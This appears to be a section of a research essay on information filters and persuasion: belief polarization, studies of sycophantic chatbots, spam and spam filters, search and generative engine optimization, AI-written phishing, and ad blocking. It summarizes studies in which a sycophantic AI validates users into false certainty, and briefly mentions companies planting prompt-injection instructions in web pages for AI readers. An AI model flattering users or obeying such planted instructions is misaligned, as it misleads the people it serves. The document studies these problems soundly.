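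The theorem assumes that both people agree on how likely each result is in each state of the world. If there are more than two possible states, the two people's priors and the test must also satisfy certain ordering conditions. Kartik and colleagues add that a particular result can still widen the gap. If two people start at 10% and 30%, a favorable result from the weaker test moves both up, to 14% and 39%, but widens the gap from 20 points to 25.

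*Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Richard Suen, 2025) shows that abundant public evidence may not settle an argument when people disagree about how biased its source is. Suppose 60% of a source's items favor a claim. An honest source would produce this share if the claim were true, but if the claim were false, so would a source that disguised a third of its unfavorable items as favorable. Two readers start at 50% on the claim, but one is 90% sure that the source is honest and the other only 10% sure. After years of reading it, the first is 90% sure that the claim is true and the second is 10% sure. An AI could therefore cause lasting disagreement without blocking any evidence, just by telling its user that the other side's sources are dishonest.

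People also seem to underestimate how much good evidence can change other people's beliefs. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) asked participants to predict how evidence would change other people's beliefs about factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants expected evidence to move others toward their own view, as the theorem predicts, but they expected better evidence to move others hardly any further. Agranov and Detkova think this could discourage people from sharing information with those who disagree.

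### Persuaders who stop writing

A persuader may also give up on people with strict filters. The drug company described earlier made an average of $5 from each patient who read its message. If a carefully researched message costs $1 and a patient's filter lets through only one in ten, the company earns 50 cents for each dollar it spends, so it will write only to patients with more open filters.

This removes the protection the patient had from knowing her filter's rule. When an item reached the filter every day, she could treat silence as a sign that it had dropped something favorable. Now silence may mean only that the company has stopped writing, so she can infer little about the drug from it. The filter can't show her the missing evidence either, because it never received it. A published standard of proof would help by giving the company a reason to write when it had strong evidence.

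*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019), an earlier version of a paper by Kartik and colleagues, identifies a related problem when senders must pay to disclose verifiable evidence. Each sender may disclose less if it expects the receiver to learn from others. Adding a sender or improving the receiver's outside information can then leave the receiver worse off.

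In *Competitive Media Capture* (2022), Alonso and Padró i Miquel model two opposed lobbies that compete to influence news channels. The lobbies make the coverage diverge, but viewers partly protect themselves by discounting extreme news.

### News providers that specialize

Disagreement can grow even when nobody hides or slants the news. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models nonpartisan providers that sell voters information about a proposed policy. With a health bill, for example, all voters might value better care equally but disagree about redistribution and the budget deficit. A provider that covers one of these issues in more depth has less room for the others, and each voter gets her news from only one provider.

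As more providers enter the market, each serves a narrower group and devotes a larger share of its coverage to the issues that divide voters. In the limit, every voter has a source that fits her exactly. Perego and Yuksel call this the "Daily Me", a term they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

Their formulas imply that a lone provider would cover only the issue on which everyone has the same preferences. Compared with that coverage, the Daily Me makes a voter's own vote about 41% more valuable to her, because she knows more about what matters to her. But it makes everyone else's votes about 29% less valuable to her, because the average correlation between two voters' opinions falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Since other people cast nearly all the votes, more competition leaves each voter worse off in a society of 22 or more people, even though news gets cheaper.

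A personal AI that selects news for its user is close to a "Daily Me", a news source tailored to one person. It may do less harm than in Perego and Yuksel's model, because their result depends on a limit to how much each voter can learn, and an AI can ease that limit by summarizing several subjects at once. Perego and Yuksel also note that competition makes society better off in most earlier models, which assume partisan news providers.

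News outlets may have a reason to lower the quality of their reporting. In *Manufactured Ignorance* (2025), Jann and Schottmüller argue that doing so makes outlets less interchangeable, which reduces price competition between them. Audiences then end up fragmented and ignorant, even if they had no biases to begin with.

### Evidence from social media feeds

Experiments on social media feeds have produced mixed results. Andrea Costa, writing for Bocconi University, describes a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

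*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may help explain that null result. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. According to a blog post about the paper, users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

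Switching the algorithm off had little effect on users' views, according to Nature Asia. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off could therefore miss the algorithm's earlier effects. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, though such identities may take longer to change than the experiment lasted, according to the University of St.Gallen.

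X's algorithm promoted conservative content and moved average opinion in one direction. This is better evidence that whoever controls a feed can influence its users than that feeds drive people apart. An assistant that agrees with each user would drive people apart more directly.

### Assistants that agree with their users

A sycophantic AI tends to validate whatever its user says. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how such a chatbot affects a perfectly rational user who initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot mentions one fact. In some rounds the chatbot chooses whatever best supports her opinion, and in the rest it picks a true fact at random.

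A user who thinks a chatbot is impartial becomes at least 99% sure of a falsehood in about half of all conversations if the chatbot always agrees with her and can invent facts. Limiting the chatbot to true facts makes this less common but doesn't prevent it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly finds that if an AI supplies only examples that fit a user's theory and she doesn't know this, she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

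Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often it is. The chatbot misleads her much less often than it misleads an unwarned user, though in some settings still more often than an impartial chatbot would. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts misleads her more than one that can invent facts, perhaps because selective truth is harder to detect. Bayes' rule implies, however, that she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considers possible.

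Experiments with real people are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating taxes and sharing a prize. Participants said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or first talked to an AI for about three minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the difference in average choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

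The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. But talking to it brought people's choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% had expected the opposite. The AI also improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer, so it probably gave people enough useful information to outweigh the effect of its sycophancy.

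When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more supportive, the gap in favor of supporting arguments doubled to 59 points. This weakened the benefit, but people's choices still weren't significantly further apart than without AI. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests companies may gain little by making their assistants even more agreeable.

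These were mostly unfamiliar problems on which people had little reason to defend an opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe a study by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. Standard models had no effect on participants' attitudes, but models instructed to be more or less sycophantic sometimes changed them. A few minutes with an assistant also may not show the effects of talking to it every day for years.

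### Whether a pleasing filter is loyal

A filter can please its user without serving her interests. The skeptical patient's cautious adviser shares her outlook but still recommends switching when the evidence is good enough, which she expects to happen 22% of the time. A filter that learned from her reactions might never recommend switching. She might take a long time to notice the difference, because both would usually recommend staying. But she chooses correctly 78% of the time with the cautious adviser and only 70% with the pleasing filter, which is no better than having no adviser.

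A principal might knowingly ask her filter not to show her bad news. A loyal filter could agree, but it should still make clear that it is leaving things out, since the daily-news example shows how badly she can go wrong if she forgets. It could offer her a count of the hidden items, but a high count would itself be bad news, so she might decline that too. It is hard to say whether the filter should then insist on showing it, but it should at least let her make that choice and change it later.

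A filter can serve its user well and still leave others worse off, as in Perego and Yuksel's model. It could instead reserve some space for issues that matter to everyone. That would make it slightly less useful to its own user, who would benefit overall only if enough other people's filters did the same.

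## Spam and spam filters

Personal filter AIs are new, but people have used software to screen their email for over twenty years. Spam therefore shows what happens when one side automates its messages and the other automates its defenses. Filters kept email usable, but spammers never gave up, and the effort to stop them strengthened a few large mail providers.

### Moves and replies

Early filters blocked messages that contained certain words, such as drug names. Spammers misspelled the words, and each new spelling needed a new rule. Statistical filters then learned from examples how much more often each word appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, and combined these likelihood ratios using Bayes' rule. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that these filters worked well at first, but that spammers soon learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious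 ones with stray punctuation.

Mail providers also began to judge senders by their record. They shared blacklists of computers that had sent spam, so spammers switched to botnets, networks of other people's computers infected with malicious software. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) tracked about 41,000 infected computers and found 81% of them on one large blacklist. Most of these were listed before they received their instructions to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. When filters looked for repeated text, spammers made every copy slightly different and sent even more spam.

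Authentication standards later let a receiving server check that a message came from the domain in its address. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer can still register a new domain and send authenticated spam from it. Modern filters use machine learning to combine clues such as the text, the links, the sender's history and how other users treated similar messages.

### A filter that expects disguise

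Most machine learning assumes that the data won't change in response to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues instead treat filtering as a game. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and he disguises a message only if that costs less than he gains by getting it through. In one version, the filter scores 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for letting through a spam message and loses 10 for blocking a legitimate one. It should therefore block a message only if

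odds of spam > (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

Suppose one message in six is spam, so the prior odds of spam are 1 to 5. A message contains two suspicious words with likelihood ratios of 25 and 80, which raise the odds to 400 to 1. The spammer then adds four words that are each three times as common in legitimate mail. Each one divides the odds by 3, so together they lower them to about 4.9 to 1, and the message gets through.

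A filter designed for spammers who add innocent words can calculate the easiest way for them to disguise a message. When a message contains two suspicious words and just enough innocent ones to pass, the filter checks whether a spammer would have turned some likely spam message into exactly this one. If so, it adds the probability of the original message to the evidence for blocking.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message:

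| Penalty for blocking a legitimate email | Spam missed, no disguise | Disguised spam missed, ordinary filter | Disguised spam missed, filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| 100 | 124 | 481 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 481 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every disguised message and blocked one or two legitimate emails. The other filter did about as well as if there had been no disguise, and it blocked no legitimate mail. A spammer who can easily disguise messages has no reason to send obvious spam, so a suspicious-looking email with no disguise is probably legitimate.

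These results are a best case, because the filter had information about how much each change reduced the spammer's benefit and how he would choose among the changes. The filter did worse when spammers replaced words with synonyms. At the lowest penalty it missed 164 of these messages, still fewer than the 408 that the ordinary filter missed.

When the two sides kept adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels instead of stabilizing. Spammers used innocent words until the filter treated them as suspicious, then dropped them, and the words started to look innocent again. Dritsoula et al. (2017) analyze equilibria in a later version of the problem that involves randomization. An unpredictable filter is harder for spammers to plan around, as with the random standard of proof discussed earlier.

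### What a million messages earn

Kanich and colleagues measured how much spam earned by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. Storm's operators sent instructions to infected computers through intermediaries. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy.

Over 26 days, almost 350 million spam messages advertising an online pharmacy brought roughly 10,500 visitors and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.5 million messages. The researchers' copy of the pharmacy site couldn't take payments, so they counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page. The orders would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $7.80 per million messages. About 2% of recipients responded to legitimate direct mail at the time, but it cost at least $250 per thousand letters.

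The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest had done as well all year, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million. They warn strongly against applying these rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a very small sample.

The pharmacy probably kept about half of the revenue, leaving the sender about $3.90 per million messages. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost around $80, so only someone who could send them much more cheaply could have profited from the campaign. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners were advertising the drugs themselves. If so, a modest improvement in filtering might have made this campaign unprofitable.

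Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, without counting costs in other countries. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the ratio for car theft at about a third of that.

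### Cutting off the money

A spammer who loses a domain name can buy another for a dollar or less, but losing a bank is much more serious. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, identified the sellers behind them and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. Few banks would knowingly accept such sellers, and even the quickest replacement account the researchers found took at least five days to set up.

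If a seller was copying a company's brand, the company could therefore make a test purchase, trace the seller's bank and complain to Visa or MasterCard. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that this didn't require a judge.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 sales networks for two years to see whether this worked. After complaints about 48 payment accounts, the sellers moved to a different bank in 69% of cases and kept the same one in about 10%. In the remaining 21%, the researchers could no longer buy anything from them. The same happened in 18% of cases where an account disappeared without a complaint, so complaints seldom stopped a seller outright. But changing banks was expensive. Banks often held back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for months, and a seller that lost its account could lose more than $1 million.

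Sellers of pirated software suffered most, and many closed, because brand owners went after all of them and kept complaining about each new account. The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and they adapted. By the end of the study, banks were processing close to 70% of drug sales under false categories such as cosmetics or groceries, up from about 10% in 2010. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions to give brand owners less to complain about.

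Pharmacies also began to screen their customers, phoning them or demanding photo identification to keep out investigators. Payment processors shared blacklists for the same purpose, as McCoy describes in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*. The screening also filtered out real buyers. One person paid to bring in customers complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through, because buyers didn't want to send identification to an illegal pharmacy.

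### Usable inboxes and stronger providers

Spam made up 80% to 90% of email traffic for several years before showing signs of decline in 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). If 85% of email is spam, someone who is sent 100 legitimate emails a week is also sent about 567 spam messages. A filter that stops 99% of the spam leaves about six messages in the inbox. If the filter also blocks one legitimate email in a thousand, the person loses one about every ten weeks and may never find out.

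Spam filters neutralize most of what spammers do, so people can use email roughly as if spam didn't exist. But nobody has become better informed, and both sides have to keep spending. Rao and Reiley note that spam would cost far more if companies didn't invest in stopping it, so their spending is worthwhile even though it only prevents a loss.

Spam has also shifted some power, mainly to the defenders. Reiley and Rao find that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email among a few providers. If a spammer sends a million messages at random to a billion accounts, a provider with 300 million accounts receives about 300,000 copies, which it can compare. A company that runs its own server for 1,000 employees receives about one and has no other copies to compare it with. Kanich and colleagues found that the popular webmail services filtered Storm's spam very well, while many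 small mail systems seemed to have no effective protection.

A large email provider can also decide whether mail from other senders reaches its users. A new mail server has no record of sending legitimate mail, so it looks much like a spammer's. An established retailer can hire specialists to protect its reputation with the big providers, but a small charity may not know that its newsletter is going to junk folders.

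Protection also varied between countries. In the Storm study, people in the United States, Japan and Taiwan were the least likely to respond to spam, and people in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria were the most likely. Kanich and colleagues think this mostly reflects differences in filter quality and public awareness, not different tastes in products.

### AI-written spam and targeted fraud

AI was writing about half of spam by April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Researchers built a detector using spam from before ChatGPT and applied it to malicious emails from Barracuda, a security company that took part in the study. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author as saying attackers mainly used AI to improve their writing, not to change their strategies. Better writing removes the spelling mistakes that once gave spam away, but it doesn't hide a sender's bad record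 or a suspicious link.

Personalization may matter more, especially for phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a link or revealing a password. In an early trial with 112 people, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails. The rate was 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of rules for phishing.

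*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested automated personalization on 7,700 people. Software searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, which did equally well whether a person or an AI had written them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also attributes the advantage of AI-written attacks mainly to information from social media rather than fluent writing. AI judges gave its emails scores of 75% to 92% for personalization, compared with 8.6% for real targeted phishing emails.

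In the political experiments described earlier, by contrast, personalization mattered less than how a model was trained. A likely reason for the difference is that a phishing email can work without winning an argument if it seems to come from someone the reader would trust, and personal details help create that impression.

Personalizing spam is profitable only if the extra clicks earn more than they cost. Suppose a criminal has 100,000 addresses, generic emails get clicks from 1% of them, and tailored emails get clicks from 3%. If tailoring costs one cent per email, each of the 2,000 extra clicks costs 50 cents. A visitor to the pharmacy in the Storm study was worth about 13 cents to the sender, which wouldn't cover that cost. But a fraud that takes $1,000 from one visitor in 200 earns $5 per click, so tailoring would easily pay for itself.

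Tailored messages also weaken the large providers' advantage, because campaigns are harder to spot when no two emails look alike. A filter AI that understands each message might compensate. In the trial with 112 people, four language models also tried to detect phishing. They sometimes did better than people but were often slightly less accurate, and those models are now several generations old. Email filters can't help with phone calls, and Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told TechRepublic that he expects cheap voice cloning to make impersonation much more effective.

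### How persuasion differs from spam

Spam filters benefit from widespread agreement about what is unwanted. When thousands of people mark a message as junk, a provider can safely hide it from most other users. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue, though, that some people do want to receive honest commercial spam. People disagree far more about which political arguments or claims about a new drug are worth reading. A filter trained on majority opinion might hide an unpopular but correct argument, or a drug advertisement that would have helped one patient in ten.

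Users can usually recognize the spam that gets through, and their reports give the filter examples to learn from. They are much worse at recognizing manipulation, as the AI Watchdog experiment found. A persuasion filter that learned from their complaints might therefore block what annoyed them instead of what misled them.

The sender's best response can differ too. A pill spammer usually has nothing better to offer, so a stricter filter only makes him disguise the same message. A standard of proof can lead a drug company to provide good trial results, and treating the company like a spammer would lose that benefit.

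Payment pressure would also work less well against most persuaders. A drug company with a legal product has no trouble finding a bank, and a political campaign can succeed without selling anything to the people it persuades.

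## Search manipulation and ad blocking

An email provider gains little by letting spam through, but many search engines and ad blockers take money from the companies whose messages they filter. This can make it hard to tell whose interests the filter serves.

### Links as votes

Google's original ranking method treated links as votes. It modeled a reader who follows a random link from the current page 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. The more often this reader would visit a page, the higher it ranked.

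The random jumps give every page a few visits, even if nobody links to it. Someone can therefore promote a page by creating a link farm, a group of, say, 1,000 worthless pages that all link to it. The promoted page then gets 851 times as many visits as a page without incoming links, or about 3,070 times as many if it links only to those 1,000 pages.

An engine can respond by letting the imaginary reader jump only to pages that people have checked. The link farm then gets no visits unless a trusted page leads to it, so manipulators try to buy or plant links on respectable websites. Engines also evaluate the pages themselves. Google's first major publicly announced update, Panda, targeted websites with low-quality content in 2011, according to *The enshittification of online search?* (2025). Its Penguin update targeted manipulated links in 2012, and Google added machine learning to its ranking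 system in 2015.

Large companies have used these tricks too. During the 2010 holiday season, the American retailer JCPenney rose to the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* (Berman and Katona, 2013) reports that Google punished the retailer for its contractor's "black hat" techniques, which raise a page's ranking without making the page more useful.

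### When manipulation improves the results

Search engine optimization, or SEO, is the practice of changing a website so that it ranks higher. Berman and Katona model only the black hat kind, and they find that even this can help users. In their model, two websites compete for the top unpaid result, and the engine ranks them by

score = quality + α × effort + error

where α measures how well manipulation works. A website earns *v* from each visitor it wins, and effort *e* costs it *e*²/2. Whichever website gains more from visitors tries harder, so manipulation improves the ranking when the better website is also the one that earns more.

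For example, suppose the websites have qualities of 6 and 4, each error is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, and α is 1. One website earns 50 per visitor and the other earns 10. Berman and Katona's formulas give these results:

| Situation | Better website ranks first |
|---|---|
| No manipulation | 68% |
| Better website earns more per visitor | 84% |
| Worse website earns more per visitor | 37% |
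| Worse website earns more, and the engine also sells an ad | 73% |

The last row assumes that visitors recognize a bad website and can easily try another link. If the better website doesn't rank first, it can buy the ad for the engine's minimum price, say 8, and still win the visitor. Ranking first saves it that 8. The worse website gains nothing from ranking first, because its visitors leave, so it doesn't manipulate the ranking.

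The engine's average income per search, however, falls from 2.56 to 2.19, because the better website needs the ad less often. Berman and Katona therefore suspect that engines fight SEO partly to protect their advertising revenue, though the engines usually say they do it to protect users.

This argument works for searches like "dresses", where a shopper can quickly recognize a bad store. It is much weaker for medical advice. A patient who reads a misleading page about a drug may believe it and stop looking, so the website that gains most from misleading her has a strong incentive to pay for the top spot.

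### Searches for product reviews

Many review websites have a strong reason to manipulate search rankings because they earn a commission when a reader follows their link to a store and buys something, an arrangement called affiliate marketing. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" from August 2022 to September 2023. They found affiliate links on 29% of the pages that Google returned, 42% for Bing and 41% for DuckDuckGo. The share was 18% for a simple research search engine and only 2.35% across a large collection of web pages.

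Higher-ranked pages had, on average, more affiliate links and more repetitive text. A commission doesn't make a review wrong, but some of the most common websites in the results were plain spam. Many of these disappeared soon after Google updated its ranking system, and then affiliate pages slowly became more common again until the next update. Despite the paper's title, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing improved more but started out worse. On all three search engines, the text of the returned pages kept getting more repetitive.

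*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 36% of the pages Google returned for a typical query in October 2023 still appeared for it in March 2024. Google completed five updates during the study, but the average quality of the websites in its results barely changed. The averages may hide larger changes for some kinds of searches.

Since September 2026, Google may have been showing altered search results to software it suspects of tracking rankings, according to trade press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026). One tracking service found altered results on 8% of its pages, and Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, estimated 5% to 20% depending on the service. Altering results makes it harder for manipulators to learn what works, much as a random standard of proof would. It could also make it harder for independent researchers to check whether the engine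 serves its users.

### Writing for AI answers

Many people now read an AI's answer instead of a list of links, so companies have started to write their web pages for the AI. The paper *GEO* (2023) named this practice generative engine optimization. It measured a page's visibility by how much of an answer came from that page, and found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%. The methods that worked included adding statistics, citations and references to authorities, and their effect depended on the subject.

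These gains come at the expense of other sources. If five pages contribute equally to an answer and one raises its share by 40%, from 20% to 28%, the other four fall to 18% each. If the other four then make equally effective changes, every page returns to 20%. The reader may still be better informed if the statistics the companies added are true and relevant.

Some evidence suggests that rewriting pages need not harm the answers. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to explain which sources they preferred, turned the explanations into rules and rewrote pages to follow them. The pages gained visibility and the answers remained as useful. *E-GEO* (2025) tested rewritten product descriptions on five AI engines that ranked competing products. Adding a short instruction to flag questionable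 content made obvious manipulation a disadvantage, and the most effective descriptions tended to become less manipulative. A filter's standard of proof has a similar effect, although an instruction that catches pushy wording may not catch a false number.

Some companies put instructions in their web pages for the AI that reads them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes attacks such as this one, known as prompt injection, from ordinary rewriting of a page.

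It is less clear how much these methods change real recommendations. Most studies give the AI a fixed set of pages, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, but a real page first has to get into the set the AI reads. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a commercial system that finds questions an AI answers without ever mentioning a given brand, then plans articles to fill the gap. The paper does not establish whether those articles cause more citations, leaving that to a future randomized trial.

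Large companies may gain most. Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search engines relied heavily on independent coverage such as reviews and news articles, while Google returned a more even mix of independent, company and social media pages. Chen advises companies to "dominate earned media", meaning coverage they haven't paid for directly, and warns smaller companies about a bias toward big brands. Independent coverage is harder to fake than a company's own page, so relying on it could make answers more accurate. But a drug company with a large publicity department can get far more coverage than the maker of an old generic, and this would produce a resource shift even if every article were true.

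### Blocking ads and detecting blockers

Ad blockers give users more direct control than search engines do. A typical blocker is a browser extension that stops the browser from contacting known advertising servers and hides ads that still get through. Volunteers maintain EasyList, the best-known list of what to block, and anyone can read it or publish a different version. About 31.5% of internet users worldwide use a blocker, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025).

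Websites responded by detecting blockers. A common method is to put a fake ad on the page and check whether it loads. In *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues (2016) found detection code on 335 (6.7%) of the 5,000 most popular websites. Only six of these visibly reacted when the researchers used a blocker, so many of the others may have been only counting blocker users. At least one of three popular extensions could already block half of the detection scripts.

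Other estimates vary widely. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019) cites one study that found ad-blocker detection on at least 0.7% of the top 100,000 websites and another that found related code on 30.5% of the top 5,000. The studies' methods and samples differed too much to treat these figures as a trend.

The contest between publishers and ad blockers need not go on forever. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, point out that laws and industry rules require ads to be recognizable to people. A blocker that examines the page as a person would can therefore recognize them too, however much the publisher disguises the code. The researchers also built a blocker that used methods borrowed from malware to hide from detection scripts. A persuader AI's arguments are harder to block this way unless the law requires the AI to identify itself.

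Publishers also tried to bargain with users. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe field experiments on the Forbes website in which refusing to show articles to people with ad blockers reduced readership, especially among less loyal readers. Showing people with blockers less intrusive ads kept more of them, and some gradually agreed to turn off their blockers for the site.

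### Paying the blocker

In 2011 Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, started letting some ads through by default. Its Acceptable Ads program sets rules for the size, placement and labeling of these ads. Small publishers can join for free, but large ones typically pay 30% of the revenue they would otherwise lose to blocking, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). Publishers challenged both blocking and the fees in German courts and lost. Users can turn the exceptions off. Another popular blocker, uBlock Origin, refused to join the program.

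The rules limit how intrusive an ad can be, but they don't ensure that it is honest. Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, collected ads with and without Adblock Plus and had people label 1,200 of them. They counted an ad as problematic if, for instance, it was deceptive, offensive or unsuitable for the viewer's age:

| Simulated visitor | Problematic ads, no blocker | Problematic ads, Adblock Plus |
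|---|---|---|
| United States, logged out | 23% | 40% |
| Germany, logged out | 34% | 39% |
| Adult account | 35% | 44% |
| Under-18 account | 26% | 47% |

The German difference was not statistically significant, but the others were. Adblock Plus users also saw fewer ads per page, which partly offsets the higher share of problematic ads among those they saw. At the American rates, they would see fewer problematic ads in total only if the blocker removed more than about 43% of all ads.

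Ad exchanges are the markets that choose which ad fills a space. The exchanges that Adblock Plus newly admitted slightly lowered the share of problematic ads, although Roongta and colleagues had suspected it of admitting bad ones. The same exchanges may instead have shown worse ads to Adblock Plus users than to other people.

Adblock Plus is less clearly disloyal than a filter AI that takes a commission from a drug maker, because it discloses its program for allowing some ads and lets users opt out. Still, it may earn money from ads it lets through but not from ads it blocks.

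### Better ads or poorer websites

Economists disagree about whether ad blocking helps users once websites and advertisers have adapted to it. Gritckevich (2021), in *Essays on Digital Advertising*, models a blocker that charges publishers and is free for users. The publisher first decides how much to invest in its website. The blocker then promises users a limit on ads, and they decide whether to install it. Finally, the blocker threatens to block every ad unless the publisher pays.

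A low limit attracts more users, which makes the threat stronger, but it also leaves less advertising revenue for the blocker to take. In the model, the blocker does best by letting through at most half as many ads as other visitors see. Users would gain if the website's quality stayed the same, but the blocker takes all the advertising revenue that its users generate, so the publisher invests less in the website. The average visitor usually ends up worse off, and so do people who never installed the blocker. The main exception is when visitors are very similar in how much they dislike ads and how much they value quality.

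If the blocker charged its users instead, publishers would keep more of their revenue, and both publishers and the average visitor would usually be better off. The blocker would also gain from a binding promise to take less from publishers, so the problem is partly one of commitment, as with the filter that can't stick to a high standard of proof.

Blocking might also lead to better ads. In *Ad Blockers and Ad Quality*, blockers remove people who would never buy the product from the audience, which can give an advertiser a reason to make ads more appealing to everyone else. Under some conditions, advertisers, websites and consumers all gain. Better here means more entertaining, so this doesn't mean that consumers become better informed about the product. *The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers* shows that competing websites can also gain by allowing blockers, because this separates visitors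 who strongly dislike ads from those who don't.

Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2018), in *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality*, estimated that each additional percentage point of visitors who block ads reduces a website's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months. If the effect is proportional, a website where 20% of visitors block ads would lose about 13% of its traffic. The affected websites also provided less content. People who use ad blockers tend to respond less to ads even when they see them, according to the American Marketing Association's *Ad Blockers Are an Opportunity, Not a Threat*, so advertisers may lose less than the number of blocked ads suggests.

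Ad blocking mostly neutralizes advertising for the user. If it leads a website she relied on to publish less, she can end up less informed, and so can readers who accepted the ads.

### The browser maker sets the rules

A browser extension can do only what the browser allows. Google, which makes Chrome and is also the largest seller of online advertising, changed how Chrome extensions work in its Manifest V3 update. Ad blockers could previously inspect each request the browser made and decide whether to stop it. Now they have to give Chrome a limited number of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google said this would improve speed and security, since some extensions had stolen users' data. Critics suspected that Google wanted to weaken ad blocking.

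The best test so far did not find the feared drop in performance. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared old and new versions of four blockers on 114 popular websites. The new versions blocked an average of 0.04 fewer ads per website, a negligible difference, and blocked trackers at least as well. Blocker companies had worked hard to adapt, and Google had relaxed some limits after they complained. The test covered only display ads on home pages with default settings, so it can't rule out problems with video ads or users' custom rules.

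Gamba and colleagues are more concerned about who made the decision. Google could change what every Chrome blocker could do without banning any of them. Firefox kept the older system, but Chrome users who prefer it have to switch browsers. Since 2019 Chrome has also filtered ads that break the standards of the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google helped found. Neither consumer groups nor the volunteers who maintain the blocking lists had formal seats in the coalition. Users probably see fewer annoying ads as a result, but they have little say in the standards.

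### Assistants that also sell advertising

A filter such as a search engine can favor its paying customers without hiding anything. In *Design of Search Engine Services*, Edelman and Lai (2016) studied similar searches that produced different page layouts. When Google gave its own flight search service a prominent place, clicks on paid ads rose by more than half, and clicks on unpaid results, which were still on the page, fell by about as much.

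AI assistants are starting to combine these roles. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) notes that assistants have begun to show ads just as many people have come to rely on them for product research. Cornelius's *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million* (2026) reports that Adblock Plus had blocked 16 million ads in AI assistants by July 2026. Adblock Plus has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. A blocker can remove a labeled ad beside an answer, but it can't easily correct an answer that favors an advertiser, because the user never sees the answer she would otherwise have received.

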